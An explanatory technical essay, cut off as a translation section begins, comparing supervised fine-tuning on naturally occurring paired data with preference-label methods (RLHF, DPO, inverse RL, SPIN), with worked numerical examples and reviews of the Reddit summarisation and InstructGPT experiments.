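# Can naturally occurring paired data replace human preference labels in training language models?

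## What paired data and preference labels are

A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from a very large collection of text that people wrote for other reasons. Pre-training alone does not make a good assistant, because the model will reproduce the errors and abuse in that text along with the good advice. Developers therefore train it further, commonly on preference labels. A preference label is an annotator's judgement, made for training, of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes training on such judgements as the dominant way of fine-tuning a model towards human goals and values.

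People also leave behind many records that resemble training data, such as a forum question with its answer or a bug report with its fix. These are naturally occurring pairs, each made up of an input and an output that people produced for their own purposes rather than to train a model. If such pairs could replace preference labels, developers could skip collecting the labels, which is slow and expensive.

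Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online *RLHF Book*, estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Ideally, annotators compare outputs from the model in training or a close relative, so a new family of models needs new labels. Outsiders can reuse little existing data, since as of 2026 Lambert finds no open model whose developers released all its human preference data and their method of collecting it. Individual judgements are fairly cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated comparison, so half a million would cost $50,000 to $350,000. But the annotation effort, with fewer than 20 trained annotators, took roughly nine months.

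Natural records already exist in bulk. Stack Overflow, the programming forum, advertises more than 58 million human questions and answers to AI developers, with feedback from users and moderators, and offers them on commercial terms. However, when the Skywork researchers added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small seed set, performance hardly changed. That finding concerns preference data rather than forum threads, but it is evidence against arguing from quantity alone.

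### How developers train on examples and on comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only prompts paired with demonstrated responses. It adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of each response given its prompt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) discusses the same procedure under its older name, behaviour cloning, which goes back to work in the 1980s on cars that mimicked human drivers. SFT treats every demonstration as correct, without ranking one above another or including examples of what to avoid.

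A reward model does a different job: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Nobody can write down the true score of a helpful answer, so developers infer scores from comparisons, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' judgements as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The formula therefore needs two responses to the same prompt, which a question with a single answer does not supply.

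A single number may not be able to represent a person's preferences. The usual justification for using one requires preferences that are stable, independent of framing and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* concedes that essentially none of these conditions holds in practice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two kinds of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote demonstrations for SFT. They then ranked outputs from the resulting model, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. In the last step the language model generated responses, received scores for them and shifted towards responses that scored well. In its basic form that step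 maximises

average r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the SFT model from which it started, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the output probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. Researchers call the second term the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange responses that score highly for no good reason. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

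Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. For any given reward, the best possible model under the KL penalty has a known form: its probability for a response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r shows that the reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

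loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Each training step in direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest adjustment for pairs the model ranks most wrongly. DPO therefore needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still needs comparisons, so a method advertised as training "without a reward model" may need just as many labels as before.

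### Three kinds of natural record

Naturally occurring pairs can be used directly for SFT. They include questions with answers, bug reports with fixes, texts with translations, and Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries. A well-known 2020 summarisation experiment used the Reddit pairs.

A natural comparison is a ranking of two outputs that people produced for their own purposes. Forum votes supply millions of these, and Wikipedia's edit history is another source, because editors often undo a change and comment that they suspect vandalism. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treated the restored text as better than the suspected vandalism, yielding 1.4 million training comparisons. Such comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so they can train a reward model or be used in DPO without annotators.

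Interaction signals come from ordinary use of a model, such as copying a response, correcting it or clicking thumbs-up. Lambert gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another, so it calls for an algorithm designed for one-sided signals. A correction yields both a new pair (the request with the corrected text) and a comparison between the corrected text and the original. One advantage of interaction signals over forum records is that they concern the model's own outputs. When ChatGPT displays two answers and asks the user to choose, the signal is hard to distinguish from a preference label, because the company set up the comparison while the user was there for an answer.

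Naturally occurring pairs can look identical in a dataset to demonstrations from two other sources. Contractors may write responses to order, as a team of about 40 did for InstructGPT's training set of some 13,000 prompts, but this replaces paid labeling with paid writing. A second model may also generate the responses. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that assumes people prefer GPT-4's responses to those of the older GPT-3.5. Such a method needs no new labels, but GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, and a model that imitates it inherits some of the effect of that feedback. Success with generated responses is therefore weak evidence about what people's existing records can do. Automatic checks are a separate case because they can rank responses without a vote or an annotator. For example, a mathematical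 answer that matches the known solution can count as better than one that does not.

### One thread, used three ways

In an invented thread on a programming forum, someone asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the items in order, and three people reply.

| Answer | Posted | Upvotes | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted by the asker | after 10 minutes | 40 | A loop that copies each item not yet seen; correct, but slow on long lists |
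| B | after 3 hours | 62 | A one-line dictionary method; correct and fast |
| C | the next day | 3 | Conversion to a set; short, but it can lose the order |

For SFT, the thread yields up to three pairs, each with the question and one answer. A model trained on all three also learns to give answer C, which fails at the task. The developer can keep only the best answer, but must decide which one that is, since the asker chose A and the voters favoured B. Any such filter already uses natural comparisons, so "training on pairs alone" often means training on pairs selected by people's votes.

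The comparisons depend on how the developer converts votes into scores. For Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* gives each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it. Answer A gets 5 + 1 = 6, B gets 6 and C gets 2. A and B tie, so only A over C and B over C are usable comparisons, and the procedure samples one of them.

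Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues chose a different rule for Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset (2023), a collection of comparisons from Reddit. Early comments tend to gather more votes because more people see them, so a higher score counts as a preference only when the higher-scoring comment was posted later. B was posted after A and still outscored it, so B over A is a valid comparison. C was posted last and scored lowest, but its low score might be due to its late arrival, so the rule excludes both comparisons with C. The two rules select none of the same comparisons from this thread.

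With paid annotation, the question becomes a prompt, the developer samples several responses from the model in training, and an annotator ranks them under written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between six and 36 comparisons. If the model produced answers like A, B and C, a competent annotator would put B first and C last, which gives all three comparisons. The model may also make mistakes that forum contributors rarely make, such as calling a function that does not exist, and votes on human answers give little guidance about those. However, the asker knows what he wanted and can try the code on his own list, while the annotator has to infer the intent from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intent may differ from what the user meant.

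### What "substitute" can mean

The strongest claim is that pairs make labels unnecessary, so a developer could train on pairs alone and lose nothing by never hiring an annotator. One argument for this draws on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour and then trains a model to maximise it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that in text generation the effect of each action is known exactly, since adding a word only extends the text. Only the reward is unknown, and in principle it could be inferred from human behaviour. The general claim would be false if labels brought a clear further gain on even one important kind of behaviour.

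A narrower claim is that pairs match labels on some tasks. Testing it requires comparing the two on each task, with the same starting model and the same prompts. The choice of judge also matters, because a model trained on annotators' labels has an advantage if the same annotators grade its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues checked for part of this problem by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model before fine-tuning, at about the same rate as the labelers who had produced the training data.

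The weakest claim is that pairs reduce the number of labels needed. Ordinary RLHF already relies on a similar assumption, because it starts with SFT on demonstrations before using any comparisons. Plotting performance against the number of labels, with and without the natural data, would test the claim. If pairs plus 5,000 labels did as well as 50,000 labels alone, the pairs would be worth a lot of money, but the developer would still need the 5,000 labels.

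### Routine and values-laden behaviour

Whether paired data can replace preference labels may depend largely on the kind of behaviour the model is meant to learn. Behaviour is routine if most competent judges would agree on its quality, as with a correct translation or a working patch. It is values-laden if its quality depends on moral, political or social judgements on which people differ, such as when to refuse a request or how to answer a question about abortion. The Python thread is routine, since anyone can run the three answers. If the question were whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, the votes would record what that forum's readers approve of, and nobody could check the answers by running them.

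The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, which includes annotators' mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where several outputs are valid for users with different intentions. Collecting more labels can average out random mistakes but cannot remove disagreement among users.

In Coyne's analysis, whether disagreement among annotators should worry a developer depends on their role. An annotator may be extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising a share of authority as a representative of the public. Agreement is a sensible check when annotators ought to converge on a standard, such as whether a patch works, but when they represent a divided public, low agreement may be the accurate result. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone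 how much of the disagreement was error.

Neither voters nor paid annotators have a strong claim to represent the public. According to Stanford's description of its dataset, Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

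Preference labels are also an unreliable standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators' responses are answers constructed on the spot rather than preferences, and that this is common for judgements about values. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If verdicts depend that much on the choice of annotators, a model trained on these labels could match them and still have learned little about what people value. This weakens the case for labels but does little to strengthen the case for naturally occurring data.

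Many responses are partly routine and partly values-laden. For example, a user who sounds distressed might ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. The dose is a pharmacological fact, but whether to state it, withhold it or first ask how the user is doing is a value judgment. Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a procedure for each. A developer could then take the dose from existing medical answers and still need annotators to judge whether to give it.

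## Theory: what a learner can infer from pairs alone

If an answer on a medical forum states the maximum dose of a painkiller, we know that somebody chose to state it, but not whether they were right to. Theorists who study imitation ask what a learner could recover from such records with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If a shortcoming remains even then, collecting more pairs will not fix it.

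### SFT copies the mixture of its sources

Suppose that for some type of request, the human replies in the training data are 50% good, 40% mediocre and 10% harmful. SFT minimises the average of −log π(response) over those replies. The mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of human replies to the model's distribution. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data, a sufficiently flexible model also gives 50% good, 40% mediocre and 10% harmful replies.

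The loss rises if the model improves on its sources. A model that matches their mix of 50% good, 40% mediocre and 10% harmful replies has an average loss of 0.943. A safer model that gave 55% good, 44% mediocre and 1% harmful replies would have an average loss of 1.088, because each harmful record would have a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.6. Further SFT would push this model back towards 10% harmful replies.

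Preference training has a different optimum. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under the KL penalty has the starting probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. The calculation below assumes that β is 1 and that annotators' comparisons produce rewards r of 2, 0 and −2 for the three kinds of reply.

| | Good | Mediocre | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 50% | 40% | 10% |
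| Multiplier, exp(r) | 7.389 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Product | 3.695 | 0.400 | 0.014 |
| Final share | 89.9% | 9.7% | 0.3% |

Harmful replies become about thirty times rarer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rewards mean that annotators prefer a good reply to a mediocre one 88% of the time, so the annotators need not be unanimous, but they must be able to recognise harm. If the harmful replies sounded authoritative and also earned a reward of 2, their share would rise from 10% to 15%, whereas SFT would have left it at 10%.

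Pairs include no examples of what to avoid, so SFT lowers the probability of replies that nobody posted only because probabilities must sum to one. It therefore does not favor an excellent reply over a dangerous one if nobody posted either.

Pairs alone also cannot identify why people wrote the harmful 10% of replies. These replies might be careless mistakes, which an ideal model would never make, or they might be replies that a minority regards as correct and the developer has misjudged. Both explanations predict exactly the same pairs, so no algorithm can tell them apart without an assumption about how people choose what to write.

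One such assumption is that people write better replies more often than worse ones. A developer who accepts it can use the logarithm of each kind's frequency as its reward and shift the mixture toward the most common kind. For example, squaring the three shares and rescaling them gives 59.5% good, 38.1% mediocre and 2.4% harmful, without any labels. This method makes the mixture worse wherever the most common reply is a bad one, and it equates what people do with what they endorse.

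### Deriving a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a more careful version of this assumption, in which people behave as though they were imperfectly maximising some unknown reward. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, set out the idea for language models as two nested problems:

Outer problem: choose r to maximise the average of log π_r(response) over the demonstrations.

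Inner problem: π_r is the model that maximises average r − KL(π ‖ π₀).

The inner problem is RLHF's objective with β set to 1. The outer problem is to find the reward that makes a model trained this way most likely to produce what people actually wrote.

The inner problem has the solution already used above, π_r = π₀ · exp(r)/Z, where Z is the sum of π₀ · exp(r) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms gives

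log π_r(response) = log π₀(response) + r(response) − log Z

Raising the reward of a demonstrated response increases the second term. Raising every reward equally achieves nothing, since log Z grows by the same amount. To improve the fit, the learner follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the reward model's parameters helps most. The first term does not depend on those parameters, and the derivative of log Z turns out to be an average over the model's own responses. This leaves

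gradient = (average of ∇r over demonstrations) − (average of ∇r over responses from π_r)

where ∇r is the direction that raises the reward of a given response. Each update therefore raises the reward of what people wrote and lowers the reward of what the model writes. The second half supplies the negative examples that SFT lacks.

For example, suppose a starting model gives 30% good, 40% mediocre and 30% harmful replies, and the demonstrations are split 50/40/10 as before. If each kind of reply has its own adjustable reward, the first gradient is its share of the demonstrations minus its share of the model's replies: +0.2 for good, 0 for mediocre and −0.2 for harmful. The updates stop at rewards of 0.51, 0 and −1.10. The learner has inferred from pairs alone that the model's harmful replies are too frequent. But at those rewards the model matches the 50/40/10 split exactly, so 10% of its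 replies are still harmful.

Solving the inner problem again after every change to the reward would take too much computation, so Zeng and colleagues alternate between updating the language model and the reward model. They improve the language model for a while against the current reward, then sample responses from it and pair each with the demonstration for the same prompt. The reward model trains on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the algorithm still uses comparisons, but it automatically labels the demonstration as preferred in every pair.

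Their paper also bounds the error from having only N demonstrations. Let L(r) be the average log-probability that π_r would assign to an endless supply of demonstrations, and L̂(r) its estimate from the N available. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(r) − L̂(r)| ≤ (C_r − C_p) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The bound assumes that every reward lies between 0 and C_r, and that π₀ assigns every possible response a log-probability of at least C_p. The paper calls this assumption mild, but C_p must be very low for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and responses of 100 tokens, at least one response must have a log-probability of −1,082 or lower, so C_p can be no higher than −1,082. With 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound then allows an error of about 15 in the log-probability of a whole response. Reducing this error tenfold would take a hundred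 times as much data.

More seriously, the proof applies only to a reward fixed before the data are examined. Training selects the reward that best fits those same demonstrations, which is where overfitting arises. A guarantee for that case would have to account for how many different rewards the model could represent. Even a perfect estimate of L would measure only how well the reward explains the demonstrators' behaviour.

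### SPIN: the same idea without a reward model

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) simplifies IRL the way DPO simplifies RLHF. At the start of each round, the developer freezes a copy of the model, π_t, and has it answer every prompt in the dataset. The model then trains on the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the chosen response, the frozen copy's answer as the rejected one, and π_t in place of π₀. The next round starts from the improved model. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues derive SPIN from IRL by writing the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, the same substitution that produces DPO.

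SPIN has the same resting point. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, any given response is equally likely to appear on the chosen and rejected sides, so the adjustments cancel. In the running example with β = 1, one perfectly optimised round would take the model from 30/40/30 to 50/40/10, and a second would change nothing.

The shortcut has a drawback, which the tutorial illustrates for DPO. A starting model splits its probability equally between responses 1 and 2 and never gives response 3, and the only comparison in the data favours 1 over 2. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once response 2 has no probability left, even if most of that probability has moved to response 3, for which there is no evidence. This cannot happen with RLHF here, because the KL penalty rules out any response the starting model never produces. Similarly, the tutorial expects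 full IRL to generalise better than SPIN because it scores fresh outputs during training. But full IRL requires the developer to hold a second model in memory and generate many more responses.

### Does the demonstration beat the model's own answer?

Both methods label every demonstration as better than the model's answer. The tutorial calls this reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality, and for text by selected experts it may well be. A forum archive is another matter. The running example shows how often the automatic verdict would be right if we drew one human reply and one model reply at random:

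| Model's replies (good/mediocre/harmful) | Human reply better | Equal quality | Model reply better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/40/30 | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| 50/40/10 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 89.9/9.7/0.3 | 5% | 49% | 46% |

For the weak model in the first row, the verdicts are noisy but right more often than wrong. For a model that already matches its sources, they carry no information about quality. For the preference-trained model from the start of this section (last row), they are wrong about nine times as often as they are right, so further training on them would move its rate of harmful replies back towards 10%.

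These errors do not average out with more data. With a flexible reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss on such pairs is lowest when the reward equals log(p/q) plus a constant, where p is the probability of the response among people and q is its probability under the current model. The reward therefore measures how much more probable a response is among people than under the model. If forum posters are curt and make spelling mistakes while the model is polite and spells correctly, curt and misspelled responses get higher reward. So the method suits a model that is clearly worse than the people it learns from, and stops being safe at about the point where the model catches up with them.

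### Where an improvement over SFT could come from

If nothing restricts the reward, IRL and SFT share a destination. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask what reward would make the demonstrators' distribution the optimum under a KL penalty. With β = 1 the answer is

r(response) = log(p(response)/π₀(response))

Inserting this into π₀ · exp(r) gives back p, the demonstrators' distribution, provided π₀ gives every demonstrated response some probability. No distribution can assign the demonstrations a higher average log-probability than p, so p is also the maximum-likelihood solution. The nested optimisation therefore has the same optimum as SFT, which maximises likelihood directly. Any advantage of IRL must come from a restriction on the reward, or from training on the model's own samples when the model cannot match the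 demonstrators exactly.

Restricting the reward can help if the restriction filters out what the developer doesn't want to copy. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured features. The fitted model matches the demonstrators' average on those features and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting model. Suppose a forum's posters are accurate but rude, and the features measure accuracy but not tone. The model learns their accuracy and keeps its original tone. But the developer chose the features, so the reward still depends on a human judgement about what matters. When the reward model is a large neural network, there is still a restriction, but nobody chose it, and it is hard to predict which habits it will filter out.

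Developers can also lower the KL weight, β, after learning a reward, which pushes the model further than the demonstrations warrant. For the model that began at 30/40/30, halving β yields 65.8% good, 31.6% mediocre and 2.6% harmful replies, clearly better than the people it learned from. This works because moving the model towards the demonstrators improved it, and moving it further in the same direction improved it again. The same step makes the preference-trained model, at 89.9/9.7/0.3, much worse. The demonstrators give harmful replies far more often than that model does, so halving β raises its share of harmful replies to 61%.

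Training on the model's own samples matters most when the model is too limited to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution. In the forum thread on removing duplicates from a Python list, one good answer used a loop and the other used a dictionary. SFT heavily penalises a model for giving either answer a low probability, so a small model may spread probability over both and over muddled hybrids that nobody wrote. Zeng and colleagues describe minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which requires samples from the model and penalises it for producing what people would not. This favours concentrating probability on one method, but that method may be the most common one, which isn't necessarily the best.

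### Do copying errors grow with the length of the text?

Zeng and colleagues also argue for IRL on the grounds that SFT trains the model only on text that people wrote, although the model must continue its own text when it answers a user. After one mistake, the context no longer resembles the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

Sun and van der Schaar give the standard result, from work by Ross and colleagues in 2011. If the model errs at a rate of ε per token when continuing human text, the expected number of errors over T tokens can grow as T²ε, because the first error can happen at any of T places, each with probability ε, and up to T errors may follow. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number can reach 10 over 100 tokens and 40 over 200. If errors didn't lead to more errors, the average over 100 tokens would be 0.1.

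Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, which reduces the growth to Tε. The learner acts, and an expert says what they would have done at each point the learner reached. For text, someone would have to correct the model's half-finished drafts. No archive contains such corrections, so a developer would have to pay annotators again. IRL doesn't need the expert, because the model can generate its own continuations and the learned reward can score them.

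Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic growth comes from the older method of analysis and largely disappears for the loss that language models actually use. The older argument counts wrong choices step by step. SFT instead maximises the probability of whole sequences, and the paper analyses it at that level. For an expert who always gives the same response to the same prompt, the shortfall of the imitator's expected score is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

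8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest total score a response can earn, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate models. Length does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the imitator loses at most about 8.5% of the maximum score, whether responses run to 100 tokens or 10,000.

The imitator and the expert produce identical text until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether we follow the expert's text or the imitator's. The shift to unfamiliar contexts therefore adds no penalty. After that first disagreement, the imitator can lose at most R. Longer demonstrations also provide more evidence about the model's parameters if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as current language models do.

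Length can still matter through R. If each token is scored separately, R grows with length and so does the shortfall, but only linearly. When experts vary their responses, as any crowd of forum users does, token-by-token scoring can bring back the worst case, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that even a learner who can consult the expert interactively cannot avoid this. When each response gets a single score, which is how annotators usually judge a chatbot's answers, their bound does not depend on length, even for varied experts.

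The guarantee assumes that some candidate model matches the expert exactly and that training finds the best fit. In the 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues object that nobody can minimise a neural network's loss exactly, and say they know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance. Yet the tutorial later repeats the quadratic result as a reason to prefer IRL. Experiments by Foster and colleagues support the newer analysis. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as episodes grew longer. The results of their simplified language generation experiments largely agree, though Foster and colleagues describe them as more nuanced.

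On balance, accumulating errors look like a weak general argument against training on pairs. The objection from the mixture still stands, however, because Foster and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of the expert, whom they explicitly do not assume to be optimal. A model could satisfy their bound and still give harmful replies 10% of the time.

### The demonstrators' ceiling, and whose demonstrations they are

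Preference labels can help a model surpass its demonstrators. Sun and van der Schaar note that users and annotators are often better at picking the stronger of two responses than at writing one, whereas a learner confined to a fixed set of demonstrations cannot explore beyond it. In the Python thread, none of the three human answers explained when each method fails. If a model happened to produce that explanation, an annotator could recognise it as better than all three.

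Labels on a model's own outputs are also limited by what the model produces. Li and Liu show that under a KL penalty, a rare response becomes more likely than a common one only if its advantage in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. Suppose an excellent answer starts at a probability of 0.1% and an ordinary one at 50%. With β = 1, the reward advantage must exceed 6.2, which corresponds to annotators preferring the excellent answer 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, a preference of 65% is enough. If the model never produces the excellent answer, no reward can reinforce it, but a pair can supply it as a demonstration if even one person has written it down.

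For this reason, Li and Liu argue that a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from. The SFT loss is the same for careless forum posts, commissioned expert answers and the filtered output of a stronger model. If SFT on weak demonstrations loses to reinforcement learning with a good reward model, the experiment may have measured a difference in information rather than in method. Li and Liu suggest comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on samples that a reward or an automatic check has selected.

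The running example shows how much the source of the pairs can matter. If the 50/40/10 model writes four replies to each prompt and a perfectly reliable annotator keeps the best, the kept reply is good 93.75% of the time. It is harmful only when all four are, which happens 0.01% of the time. SFT on the kept replies would reproduce those shares, which beat the 89.9% good and 0.3% harmful from preference training with β = 1. The training step only imitates prompt-response pairs, so the improvement comes entirely from the annotator's choices.

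The source of the demonstrations also matters in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. For summarisation, Zeng and colleagues used Reddit posts as prompts but replaced the posters' own summaries with ones from a larger model trained on preference labels. Their dialogue experiment used UltraChat, a collection of machine-generated conversations. Gains in these experiments can show that IRL extracts more than SFT from good demonstrations, but not whether the Reddit users' own summaries would have worked as well.

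## Experiments that compare imitation of existing pairs with preference labels

### Reddit posts and their writers' own summaries

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models on these summaries, then measured how much preference labels added. The models are small and old by current standards, but the design is still informative because the models trained with labels had first learned from the same Reddit posts and summaries as the models trained without them.

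The OpenAI researchers kept 123,169 of about three million posts, mainly by selecting forums that a general reader could follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They used about 95% of these post-summary pairs for SFT. Paid labelers then made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of the same post, some written by models and some by the posters. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

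Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters wrote. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with preference labels, and about 70% of the time for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with them. For an SFT model ten times the size of the smaller one, the rate was only 43%. Since 50% would mean parity with the posters, the SFT model's summaries were rated slightly below the ones it was trained to imitate, while summaries from both models trained with preference labels were rated well above the posters'.

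Results were similar when labelers scored summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave the top score to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, and 45% of those from the model of the same size trained with preference labels. The SFT model's result fits the theory's prediction that an imitator will be about as good as the people it copies.

The models trained with labels gained partly by writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the larger model's summaries over the posters' own from about 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's lead over SFT.

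The labels also changed what the model was trained to do. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how well it would inform someone who could not read the post. Reddit users write TL;DRs for people who can read the whole post, and can be curt or funny. In one example, a young man asks for advice about a date at the beach. His own summary mentions that he is terrified, while the summary from the model trained with labels adds that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there. Labelers saw the largest improvement in the coverage of important information. Training on a few hundred summaries written for people who could not read the post might have produced some of the same improvement, but the experiment did not test that.

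More imitation would probably not have closed the gap. SFT raises the log-probability of human summaries, but when labelers compared two summaries from models trained with labels, they preferred the one with the higher log-probability under the SFT model at most 50% of the time. The reward model predicted their preference 62% of the time. Using a larger SFT model did not reliably improve its predictions. The reward model also became unreliable when the researchers weakened the KL penalty too far. Labelers liked the resulting summaries less and less, and the reward model's scores eventually ran opposite to their preferences.

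Stiennon and colleagues also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with labels did much better than its SFT counterpart and came close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on the articles' reference summaries. Its summaries were only about half as long as the fine-tuned model's, which would have made direct comparisons hard to interpret, so the researchers collected quality scores and plotted them against length. At similar lengths, the model trained with labels nearly matched T5, a Google model fine-tuned on the news summaries.

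Those news summaries were poor examples to imitate. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. Even with thousands of such pairs, a developer could therefore do better by copying the opening of each article than by training a model on the pairs.

Stiennon and colleagues regret that they could not afford to commission a matching quantity of high-quality demonstrations for comparison. For naturally occurring pairs, the more important missing comparison is SFT on only the best pairs in the dataset. If 23% of the roughly 117,000 training summaries deserved the top score, the dataset already contained about 27,000 excellent pairs. SFT on those alone might have done far better than SFT on everything, but someone would have had to judge the summaries' quality to find them.

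### InstructGPT against a million existing examples

Ouyang and colleagues made a comparison that went beyond summarising Reddit posts when they built InstructGPT. They fine-tuned copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples each from two public collections, FLAN and T0. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced FLAN, describes a mixture of more than 60 existing datasets rephrased as instructions, such as a request to decide whether a film review is positive. These collections contain text that people wrote for their own purposes, but they are only partly natural because researchers assembled the datasets to train or test models.

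Labelers compared outputs from InstructGPT, the FLAN model and the T0 model with those of the SFT model, which was trained on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model's 29.8% and the T0 model's 26.8%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

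Preference labels explain only part of InstructGPT's large lead over the FLAN model. The SFT model, which also hadn't trained on comparisons, beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, SFT leads FLAN by 0.86 and InstructGPT leads SFT by 1.02, so nearly half the gap came from replacing existing datasets with demonstrations written specifically for training. This split is only rough, because the two leads together predict that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time, rather than the measured 78%.

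Training on a million examples from public datasets worked less well than training on 13,000 examples closer to what OpenAI's customers asked for, and Ouyang and colleagues blame the choice of tasks. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, compared with 57% for open-ended generation and brainstorming. The public datasets probably also lacked the variety of real requests.

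The test conditions also favoured InstructGPT. Its test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though from different customers, and the main judges belonged to the team that had produced the demonstrations and rankings. But the FLAN and T0 models also got a little help from the labels, because the researchers used the reward model to pick the best saved version of each.

Preference training initially made GPT-3 worse at several public reading-comprehension and commonsense benchmarks and at translating French into English. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning largely fixed this. The models might therefore rank quite differently on a test made up of routine tasks like these.

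### Translation, where existing pairs are plentiful

Translation should suit imitation better than almost any other task. Governments, publishers and companies translate documents for their own readers, and competent judges mostly agree on whether a translation is right. Developers have long trained translation systems on parallel corpora, collections of texts paired with their translations.

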